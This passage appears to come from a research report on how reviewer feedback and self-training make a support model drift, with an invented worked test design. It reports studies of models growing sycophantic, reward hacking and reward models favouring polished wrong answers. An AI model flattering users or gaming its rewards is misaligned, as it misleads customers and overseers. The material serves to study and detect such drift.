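The share of wrong drafts levels off at 40% when 10% of the training answers are checked, and keeps falling when 20% are. The threshold is one checked answer in six. Selection multiplies the share of wrong drafts by at most 1.2 per round, and at that threshold the checked answers multiply it by 5/6, which offsets even the largest increase. The support team trains on 1,100 approvals and 500 rewrites a month, so about 270 rewrites with verified facts would be enough, not counting those that only make the tone warmer.

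Experiments with image generators show both outcomes. Ferbach's team took a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and retrained it ten times on its own pictures. When they selected pictures that a classifier labeled as airplanes, the model ended up generating little else. When they instead selected pictures that the classifier labeled with high confidence, regardless of class, the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions became steadily more uneven. Reviewers who reward a confident tone could similarly change the content of answers indirectly.

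When two thirds of each training set was real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal. The average reward still rose at first, then levelled off. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which some of the pictures were selected maliciously, and a limited amount of real data didn't stop the model from drifting.

### Where the rounds lead

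If a loop of this kind runs for long enough, it ends up at whatever the reviewers believe. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove this for linear regression, where a model estimates a list of numbers θ from data. In each round, the model generates new data from its current estimate, a verifier rejects the points that don't fit its own beliefs, and the model makes a new estimate from the rest. Let θ* be the truth, θ_c the centre of the verifier's beliefs, and θₖ the estimate after k rounds. Then

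average of ‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × (average of ‖θ₀ − θ_c‖²) + noise

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks every round, and the noise disappears if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The truth, θ*, isn't in the formula. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate gets to θ_c but not where it ends up.

Suppose customers ask how many days it takes to move their books from another program. The true average is 10 days, the reviewers believe it is 9, and the model's drafts give 12. If each round closes a third of the gap between the drafts' estimate and the reviewers' belief, the estimate goes from 12 to 11, 10.3, 9.9, 9.6, and on towards 9. The error falls from two days to about a tenth of a day in three rounds, then grows towards a whole day, so an audit after the third round would test the model at its most accurate.

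Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the verifier is unbiased, the model keeps improving until it reaches the truth. If the verifier has a small bias, the model improves at first and then levels off or gets worse. If the bias is large, the model ends up worse than it started. They consider the small-bias case the most realistic. It is also the case most likely to mislead a team, because the early rounds do improve the model.

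Their experiments with real models are consistent with this. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the best 10% of its own output, as judged by a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits. It reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Verifiers trained on fewer real digits gave smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline.

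In another test, a small language model wrote summaries of news articles for 15 rounds. In each round, it trained on the top eighth of its summaries, ranked by how many words they shared with human-written ones. Its scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without this filter, they fluctuated.

In both experiments, the verifier had information that the model lacked, namely the real digits and the human summaries. Such information separates the loops that improve a model from those that don't. A reviewer who opens the customer's account adds new information with every verdict, while one who judges a draft by how it reads adds only their own taste. Repeated rounds therefore correct the errors that reviewers can recognise but entrench the ones they would approve.

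The proof covers only linear regression, where error is the distance from a single right answer. A support reply can be right about the refund and wrong about the invoices, so the reviewers' influence may improve one part of the reply while making another worse.

### Repetition without selection

The covariance formula from the previous section predicts that training a model on its own output changes nothing on average if every output counts equally, so such training doesn't necessarily exaggerate the model's quirks.

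Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested repeated training with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and pessimism about Nvidia's share price. They gave a model one of the traits by training it on a small set of examples, had it write new text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text without anyone selecting the outputs, and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each new model showed the trait, from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplified if the score rose by at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later.

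The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When the models trained on documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. When they trained on chat answers, amplification was fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in one set-up with 24 starting examples but faded when the researchers added two more. When they repeated that set-up ten times from the same starting model with new random seeds, the trait never grew. Sycophancy grew in five of ten repeats. The models that became more extreme usually also became less coherent, and one ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

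Preference training, by contrast, made traits grow over a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The researchers used DPO to make each new model prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, and continued training from the latest version. The answers mostly remained coherent, but their sentences became much shorter. When each cycle started from the original model instead, the growth in traits mostly disappeared.

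No reviewer took part, because the preference for the latest model was built into the training data. This setup resembles a support team whose reviewers always slightly prefer the current house style to the old one. The experiments used small datasets and only 12 questions per trait, so they are better evidence about which kinds of training amplify a trait than about how fast it would grow in a product.

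Selection can also happen without people. In consistency training, a model learns to give similar answers across different attempts or phrasings, using its own outputs in place of human verdicts. In one version, the model generates three answers to each question and trains on the one it assigns the highest probability. In another, it revises its draft and trains on the revision. Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven such methods on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*.

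To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave each model a simple arithmetic problem along with a user's wrong answer and checked whether the model agreed. Consistency training usually increased sycophancy, reducing it in only 25% of 174 runs. But it usually reduced two other problems. Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, fell in 63% of 175 runs. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour in general, fell in 72% of 160 runs.

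The likely reason is that sycophantic answers follow a fixed template of agreement and praise, so a method that favours consistency between answers favours them too. Reward hacking took many different forms and tended to disappear. If the same is true of factual errors, repeated training would remove random slips from the support team's drafts but keep a wrong deletion period that nearly every draft repeats.

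Africa and Mani also trained models on a single answer to each question, with no selection or revision. Sycophancy then changed by −0.7 percentage points, compared with +4.2 for picking the most probable answer and +7.8 for self-revision. Selecting answers with an outside reward model also increased it. This supports the view that selection, rather than self-training as such, amplifies sycophancy, although the differences between methods were noisy. In a comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions but hardly changed in those already trained to follow instructions, so a company that starts from an ordinary chat model may face less risk. Each model went through only one pass, so the experiment can't show how the effect would build up over several.

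### The goblins

A habit can also survive after the reward that created it is gone. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become strangely overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

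With GPT-5.4 the increase was much larger, and this time the company traced it. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses.

The instructions explained part of this, since playful writing is more likely to mention goblins. The rest came from training, in which OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. Its engineers compared how that reward scored different answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers without them. Nobody had meant to reward these words, but they happened to appear in the kind of writing that the reward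 favoured.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the instructions for the Nerdy personality, which 2.5% of responses used. But the reward also affected answers without those instructions. As mentions of the creatures became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in the other answers.

The habit then got into the training data. OpenAI reuses some of the answers its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of these answers mentioned the creatures, so later models learned to imitate them, which put more creatures into the next set of answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most mentions of frogs were justified.

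OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming tool.

This is good evidence that a surface pattern can spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it and carry over into the next model. It doesn't show drift in accuracy, since an answer that mentions a goblin can still be correct. The reward also came from a signal OpenAI designed, not from reviewers' approvals. OpenAI didn't train a version of GPT-5.5 without the reused answers, so it's unclear how much of the increase those answers caused.

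Goblins were also unusually easy to find, because anyone can search for the word and hardly any answer about spreadsheets needs it. Even so, the habit lasted through several releases. The wrong deletion period in the support team's records would be harder to find. Someone would first have to suspect the figure, and a search for "60 days" would also return every correct answer that mentions 60 days.

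### Fewer kinds of draft

Each round of selection removes some kinds of draft, so those that remain are more alike. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance of the reward shrinks towards zero when a model trains only on selected outputs. In the long run, the model produces only the kinds of output that reviewers like most, out of those the original model could write. The average reward also rises fastest when outputs differ most, so approvals may stop increasing simply because the drafts have become too similar.

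This makes mistakes harder to undo. If the support team's reviewers never changed their habits, only about 5 of the model's 2,000 monthly drafts would be correct after 40 rounds. Careful reviewing would then take eight rounds, instead of two, to bring the share of wrong drafts back down to 20%. If the correct drafts had disappeared, the reviewers would have to write the right answer themselves. Forty rounds take more than three years at one a month, but just over eight days at one every five hours.

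Variety may last longer when reviewers want different things. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues prove that when several different reward functions select the outputs, the model can, under certain conditions, settle into a stable mix that serves each of them (*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, 2026). Six reviewers with different tastes could therefore preserve several styles of reply. But their differences would do little to correct the deletion period if all six overlook the same wrong number.

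### Reviewers who get used to the house style

The calculations so far assume that the reviewers' taste stays the same while the model changes. In practice, someone who reads dozens of the model's replies a day may start to think that this is how a reply should sound. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe this with a simple rule:

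new taste = (1 − α) × old taste + α × average of the model's current outputs

where α is how quickly people adapt. When a model trains only on selected outputs, any kind of output can then take over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's drafts and the reviewers' taste. By the end, the reviewers' taste matches the model exactly. They would be satisfied with the drafts and have no reason to report a problem.

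In a simulation with the same ten classes of photographs, the simulated users started with a preference for airplanes, and airplanes rose from about 10% of the model's pictures to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users started with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real photographs made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed nearly equal with either starting preference.

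The simulation doesn't show that changing tastes cause the takeover. The users started with a strong preference for airplanes and adapted by only 1% per round, so airplanes would probably have won even if tastes had stayed fixed, as they did in Ferbach's experiment. Wei and colleagues found that the rate of adaptation mainly affected how quickly tastes shifted, not whether one class took over.

Some evidence suggests that people do adapt to a model. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which a biased writing assistant shifted its users' opinions on the topic they were writing about, and others in which AI help changed the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's text. Reviewers may be more or less easily influenced than people writing with AI. The support team could check by giving the same drafts to its reviewers and to a few experienced agents who have never worked with the model. If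 the reviewers approve many more of the wrong drafts than the other agents do, they have probably got used to the model's style.

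## Testing for drift with inconsistent feedback

When a support model's answers change after a month's training, the reviewers' verdicts may not be the reason, because training can change a model's habits whatever verdicts it uses. An engineer can separate the two effects by training several copies of the model, none of which goes into service. The engineer trains one copy on the real verdicts and the others on inconsistent feedback, meaning verdicts that contradict each other or that the engineer assigns at random.

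No published study uses this whole design. It combines experiments with random labels and rewards with research on contradictory verdicts. Most of this work concerns mathematics or general chat.

### Three copies of one model

All the copies start from the model now in service and train for the same number of steps. The real copy trains on the month's records as they are.

For the shuffled copy, the engineer randomly reassigns the 1,100 approvals among the 2,000 drafts, so a wrong draft is as likely to be approved as a right one. For each of the 500 rewrites, a coin toss decides whether the rewrite or the original draft is marked as preferred. If the method is imitation, the engineer should leave out the rewrites for both copies, because the model would learn from a rewrite's text regardless of its verdict.

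For the contradictory copy, the engineer adds pairs of near-identical drafts to the real records. One version might have a numbered list and the other the same facts in a paragraph. Each pair goes in twice, with a different version preferred each time. If m is the quantity inside σ in the DPO formula, the two records together contribute

log σ(m) + log σ(−m)

which is highest at m = 0. The contradictory pairs therefore train the copy to treat the two versions as equals. They have a similar effect on a reward model. In the earlier list example, the reward model gave lists a bonus of 0.64 because they won 65.5% of comparisons. If the engineer adds an equal number of contradictory pairs, lists win 57.75% of all comparisons and the bonus falls to 0.31.

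The three copies and the starting model then answer the same held-out questions. An auditor checks the answers against the company's policy without knowing which model wrote each one, and a script counts lists, greetings and words.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The real copy becomes more accurate and the shuffled copy doesn't | The verdicts taught the model something about accuracy |
| Both become more accurate by the same amount | Training helped, but the verdicts didn't |
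| The real copy uses more lists and becomes less accurate, while the shuffled copy stays the same | The verdicts are pushing the model towards drift |
| Both use more lists | The training itself favours lists, so better reviewing wouldn't stop it |
| The contradictory copy uses fewer lists than the real copy and is at least as accurate | The preference for lists wasn't helping accuracy |
| The contradictory copy uses fewer lists and is less accurate | The lists were useful, for example in menu instructions |

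One round of training may change too little to measure. In the earlier example, imitation raises the share of wrong drafts from 20% to 23.1% in the real copy and leaves it at 20% in the shuffled copy, a difference of 3.1 points. If the team audited 400 answers from each copy, the measured difference would typically be off by 2.9 points through chance alone. The team would need about 2,800 answers from each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

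After five rounds the difference would be 18 points, and 400 answers would be plenty to detect it. An engineer who doesn't want to wait five months can train the test copies harder, for example with reinforcement learning at a low β. This can also cause overoptimisation, so the result shows the direction in which the verdicts shift the model but doesn't predict how fast the model in service will drift.

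### What random error does to drift

Suppose tired reviewers click the wrong button for 20% of drafts, regardless of what the draft says. The approval rates of 60% for wrong drafts and 50% for right ones become

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50

Each round of imitation now multiplies the ratio of wrong to right drafts by 1.12 instead of 1.2, so wrong drafts become the majority in the thirteenth round instead of the eighth. Random error therefore slows drift without reversing it, and would slow improvement in the same way if reviewers favoured correct drafts. Harder training offsets much of the delay. For example, reinforcement learning on these noisier verdicts with β = 0.1 would still make 74% of drafts wrong.

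Automated checkers make random errors too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They summarise a checker's errors with

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J equals the approval rate for correct answers minus the approval rate for incorrect ones. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. In the January example, the support team approved 56% of correct drafts and 50% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.06. In the drift example, J is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and flipping 20% of the verdicts moves it to −0.06.

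Gupta and Joshi describe a theory in which a model learns more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. Experimental results mostly match this theory. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, even though J was 0.4. Wrong approvals do more damage than wrong rejections. In a programming experiment with J at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were wrong approvals and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

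Some training methods give certain errors extra weight. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a question, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If 8 of 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded answer gets a weight of 1. If only one answer earns the reward, its weight is √15, or about 3.9.

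*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied models that are rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. When few answers agreed, the majority was often wrong, but GRPO gave these least reliable rewards the most weight because it divides by the rewards' standard deviation. Removing that division raised one model's accuracy from 73.0% to 75.0% on the same mathematics test.

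### Preference training with flipped verdicts

If the engineer knows the share ε of verdicts that are randomly wrong, a method called robust DPO can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the corrected loss, the quantity that training lowers, as

[ (1 − ε) × L(preferred, other) − ε × L(other, preferred) ] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the verdicts contain no information to recover.

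This correction doesn't help with drift, because removing random errors from biased verdicts makes the bias easier to learn. The same calculation turns the support team's 56% approval rate back into (0.56 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 60%, and the drift returns to full speed.

Newer methods try to identify which verdicts are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model in training to judge each pair of answers. If the model clearly favours the preferred answer, the method mostly keeps the verdict. If it clearly favours the other answer, the method partly reverses the verdict, and if it barely favours either, the method treats the pair more like a tie. Across 57 comparisons, the resulting models had an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

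*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) casts doubt on this explanation of the gains. The researchers flipped known verdicts and found that PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly across flipped and unflipped pairs, while their own method concentrated its corrections on the flipped ones. As they raised the share of flipped verdicts from 10% to 30%, the new method's win rate against DPO trained on clean verdicts rose from 53.4% to 55.1%. The added errors can't have taught the model anything useful, so the verdicts don't explain that increase. A reward model judged these comparisons, and it may score polished responses higher.

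A method that relies on the model's own preferences could backfire for the support team. If most verdicts favour polish, a careful reviewer's verdict for a plain, correct answer will conflict with those preferences, and the method might reverse it.

The closest published match to the shuffled copy is a side experiment in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025). Annotators had recorded which of two preferences was stronger, and the researchers flipped these labels with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. At 50% the labels are pure noise, so the researchers used that run to test what the labels had contributed. Both versions of their method won fewer comparisons in that run, which shows that the labels mattered. Yet as the noise increased, one version became slightly better at predicting preferences on test data, perhaps because noise reduced overfitting. An engineer who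 tracked only that measure would have wrongly concluded that the noisier labels were better.

Real reviewers' errors often depend on the answer being reviewed. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated errors whose probability depended on features such as length, and ordinary DPO's performance fell quickly as the errors became more common. Verdicts that are consistently wrong in one direction need a separate test.

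### Gains from random rewards

The best-known result on inconsistent feedback comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model's accuracy started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1.

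Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from rewards unrelated to correctness when tested on a 2025 competition, whose problems were newer than the model's training data.

An improvement during a loop therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the verdicts. If the support model's accuracy rose from 82% to 86% after a month of training on approvals, but a copy trained on shuffled verdicts also reached 86%, the team would be wrong to credit its reviewers for the gain.

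### Three explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a probability. If the limit is 1.2 times the old value, a word fragment with a probability of 0.8 can gain 0.16, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This difference makes training favour what the model already tends to do, even though random rewards should cancel out on average.

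Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before training with random rewards, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. With random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. Making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python raised Qwen's accuracy by 15 points without any training, but lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 21.6 points. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably raised accuracy.

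Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, both rates were zero. Wu's team then generated new arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the supposed memorisation to particular layers of the model. But it treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it is trying to explain.

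Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the chat format used in training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that another Qwen model averaged 50.2% on five tests before training, and 52.8% after training with either random rewards or rewards for correct formatting alone. That model may have learned little from random rewards except how to present an answer. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained version given a few worked examples in its prompt.

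Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and memorisation as the main cause. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of cases in their runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and accuracy often rose without it. They also found gains in a stronger Llama model, while a smaller Qwen model that may have seen the test didn't improve in the same way. They conclude that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are already correct. If n of G answers are correct, the average damage is

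n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

This formula explains why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve. Perfect rewards would push the model towards correct answers by the same amount, n(G − n)/G, so on average the damage cancels that push exactly. The stronger Llama model isn't reliable evidence against memorisation either because, according to Chen's team, both its base model and the model it learned from show signs of having been trained on the test. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

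### Random rewards as a probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use random rewards as a measuring tool in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They prove that if a coin toss sets each reward, independently of the question, the answer and the earlier training, the reward carries no information about correctness. Training would go the same way with a completely different answer key, so any improvement must come from what the model could already do and from its input.

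They tested this on OLMo-2, whose developers publish versions from many stages of training. One version came from the end of general training on mostly web text, and another from soon after the switch to more carefully selected material. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. The earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5 when the answers came from the earlier version. When the answers came from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The number of correct answers in the training data can't explain the differences between the two versions, which weakens Chen's explanation. The problems were newly generated, so memorised test answers can't fully explain the gains either.

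The input also mattered. Mao's team replaced the questions with random word fragments but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best run, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never went above 23%. A support model's standing instructions could likewise help even a shuffled copy improve.

Results varied widely between runs. When the later version trained on its own answers, four of eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from that stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. An engineer who trained only one shuffled copy could get almost any result, so the test needs several copies of each kind, trained with different random seeds.

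### From mathematics to support replies

These experiments depend on skills the model already has. Random rewards can bring out arithmetic, and they might bring out a habit of reading the policy when it is part of the input, but they can't supply a fact the model has never seen, such as a deletion period. A shuffled support copy will probably gain less accuracy than Qwen did on MATH-500, though its style may still change.

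Drift also depends on the training method, since imitation and ordinary DPO don't use clipping. With imitation, a shuffled copy should stay close to the starting model, much as sycophancy barely changed when Africa and Mani trained models on unselected answers.

Random rewards in the mathematics experiments also change with every new answer, while shuffled verdicts stay fixed. If half of the 2,000 drafts contain lists, the approval rates of drafts with and without lists will typically differ by about 2.2 percentage points after one shuffle. A reward model can learn this accidental preference, and reinforcement learning will then consistently reinforce it. Repeating the test with several shuffles shows how much change such accidents can produce, and the real copy's change should be clearly larger.

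The studies of random error assume that every correct answer is equally likely to be marked wrong, and that every incorrect answer is equally likely to be marked correct. This may be roughly true when a program compares final numbers. But a reviewer's chance of approving a wrong refund period depends on how friendly the message sounds, so J can differ between styles of draft. The team should calculate J separately for friendly and blunt drafts.

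Customers ask the same things every month, so it's easy to repeat the MATH-500 problem by accident. The engineer should take the held-out questions from after the last month that any copy trained on, and remove those that closely match earlier questions. Otherwise the real copy can score well by repeating last month's approved answer about refunds.

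## Testing for drift with misleading feedback

Comparing real copies with shuffled ones shows whether the reviewers' verdicts changed the model, but not whether it learned to be accurate, to be polished, or some of both. These are hard to tell apart in the ordinary records, because accurate drafts are often polished too.

Suppose that of 1,000 drafts, 700 are right and polished, 120 are right and plain, 40 are wrong and polished, and 140 are wrong and plain. A reviewer who looks only at polish approves 740 drafts, about 95% of which are right. A reviewer who checks only accuracy approves 820. The two reviewers give the same verdict on 840 drafts, so only the other 160 can show which criterion a reviewer is using. Reward models also learn slowly from exceptions like these, as *WorldPM* found for comparisons that a short answer won.

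Suppose a reward model gives a draft *a* points for being right and *b* points for being polished. The predicted probability that reviewers choose a right, polished draft over a wrong, plain one is then σ(a + b), where σ is the logistic function. If they choose it 95% of the time, a + b is about 2.94. The verdicts would be the same whether all of that weight was on accuracy or all of it was on polish.

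Reviewers choose a right, plain draft over a wrong, polished one with probability σ(a − b). If they choose the right draft 60% of the time, a − b = 0.41, which gives a = 1.67 and b = 1.27. If they choose it 40% of the time, the two weights swap, and the reward model scores the wrong, polished draft higher.

### Crossing accuracy with polish

The remedy is to write the missing drafts on purpose, so that every question has all four kinds. For the departing customer's question about old invoices, they might be:

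| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sorry to see you go! Your invoices stay available for 30 days after you close the account, so please export them before then. | Invoices are deleted 30 days after closing. Export them first. |
| Wrong | Sorry to see you go! Your invoices stay available for 60 days after you close the account, so please export them before then. | Invoices are deleted 60 days after closing. Export them first. |

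A matched pair has a correct, polished draft and a wrong, plain one, so the more accurate draft is also the more polished one. A conflict pair has a correct, plain draft and a wrong, polished one.

A language model can write most of these versions, but someone has to check that only the style changed. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of how well reward models adapt to different users' tastes, did part of this check by counting words. Assertive words appeared at a rate of 0.024 in its confident answers and 0.0005 in its unconfident ones, while hedging words appeared at rates of 0.003 and 0.069. Its warm answers scored 0.971 on an automatic measure of sentiment, and its cold ones still scored 0.701, so they were cold only by comparison. These measures confirm that the styles differ, but a person has to check against the policy that the facts stayed the same.

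An engineer can run a crude version of the test on an existing reward model without training anything. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) added a warning to right answers and a reassurance to wrong ones. In one example, the reward model first preferred the correct answer, that the Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776. It switched to July 4 after the correct answer was given a warning that it might be misleading and the wrong one a note that it was helpful and safe. A warning that an answer may be misleading is a claim about its content and not purely a matter of style, so a greeting or a numbered list would be a cleaner test.

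### A worked design

This example and its results are invented. The engineer takes 600 old questions that the written policy settles and puts the relevant policy text in each prompt, so that the model could answer every question correctly. The engineer trains on 400 of them and holds back the other 200, which cover different subjects. Each training question supplies one matched pair and one conflict pair, for 800 pairs in total.

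Four kinds of copy train on these pairs with DPO:

- The accuracy copy learns to prefer the right draft in every pair.
- The polish copy learns to prefer the polished draft in every pair. Its verdicts on the 400 conflict pairs are misleading, which is half of the total.
- The mixed copy gets misleading verdicts on 200 of the conflict pairs, or 25% of the total.
- The reviewers' copy gets the verdicts of the team's own reviewers, who judge the pairs at their usual speed. They choose the right draft in nearly every matched pair but the polished error in 240 conflict pairs, so about 30% of their verdicts are misleading.

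The engineer trains each kind five times with different random seeds and takes two measurements on the held-out questions. For each conflict pair, a script records which draft has gained more probability since training began, the same comparison that DPO makes. Each copy then writes its own answers, which go through the same blind audit as in the shuffled test.

| Model | Misleading verdicts | Right draft gained more | Own answers correct |
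|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | not applicable | 82% |
| Accuracy copy | 0 of 800 | 90% | 86% |
| Mixed copy | 200 of 800 | 58% | 81% |
| Reviewers' copy | 240 of 800 | 45% | 78% |
| Polish copy | 400 of 800 | 12% | 70% |

The reviewers' copy falls between the accuracy and polish copies, closer to the polish copy. The last column needs more caution because, with 200 answers from each model, chance alone produces differences of about 4 points. The drop from 82% to 78% is therefore weak evidence of a real change. The polish copy's drop of 12 points is about three times what chance alone produces.

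The engineer can also use the algebra to estimate how many corrections would undo the bias. In the reviewers' verdicts, the polished, wrong draft beat the plain, correct draft 240 times and lost 160 times. If the engineer adds 80 checked conflict pairs in which the correct draft wins, the score is 240 to 240, and a reward model would weight accuracy and polish equally. For the correct draft to win 75% of the time, the engineer would have to add 560 pairs instead of 80. The polish copy's verdicts would need 400 corrections to reach a tie.

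These estimates assume that a copy trains on the corrections and the errors together. A copy that has already learned the bias may need fewer corrections or more. To find out, the engineer can train the polish copy further on corrected pairs from new questions and repeat both measurements after every 50 pairs. If the right draft gains more in at least half of the held-out conflict pairs after 150 corrections, but the copy's own answers are still only 74% correct, the corrections have so far improved its choices more than its writing.

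The reviewers' 240 wrong choices show their bias without training a model. The copies are used to measure how much of that bias a model learns, because models learn some of a supervisor's errors better than others.

### What a model learns from a wrong supervisor

The first large study of this was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by OpenAI researchers. They fine-tuned strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels from weaker ones, without correcting the labels, and measured

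(student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak supervisor's accuracy)

A student that just copied its supervisor would score 0, and one that did as well as if it had trained on correct labels would score 1. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often scored above 0.5, so they had avoided many of their supervisors' mistakes. But they usually scored only about 0.1 on the task most like the support team's, which was predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT's answers. This is what reward models are trained to do.

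The students still picked up some errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. In early experiments with different kinds of error, students did better when the errors were hard to imitate, but a reviewer's preference for polish is very easy to imitate.

On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers trained a simple classifier, with correct labels, to read the answer from a model's internal activations. It reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model already fine-tuned on the flawed labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had apparently not erased the information needed to answer correctly, and had even made it easier to read out. A modest number of corrections could therefore plausibly repair the polish copy, although the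 researchers used correct labels freely and didn't test how few would be enough.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares random errors with systematic ones. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on texts that solved the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0%. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size tested, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the lengths of the solutions. In larger models, he kept the scored wrong answers the same and changed only whether a learnable rule selected them. Adding the rule moved the correct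 answers' share from 5 points above 50% to 7 points below.

So models may ignore some of the mistakes tired reviewers make but still learn a preference that reviewers apply consistently. However, one false rule in the study was an exception, and training from scratch on mathematics is very different from fine-tuning a support model. Checking the verdicts for consistency wouldn't expose the problem. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written, and their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct.

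Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why a supervisor's error rate isn't enough to predict the damage. In the simplest version of their theory, with one supervisor,

student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

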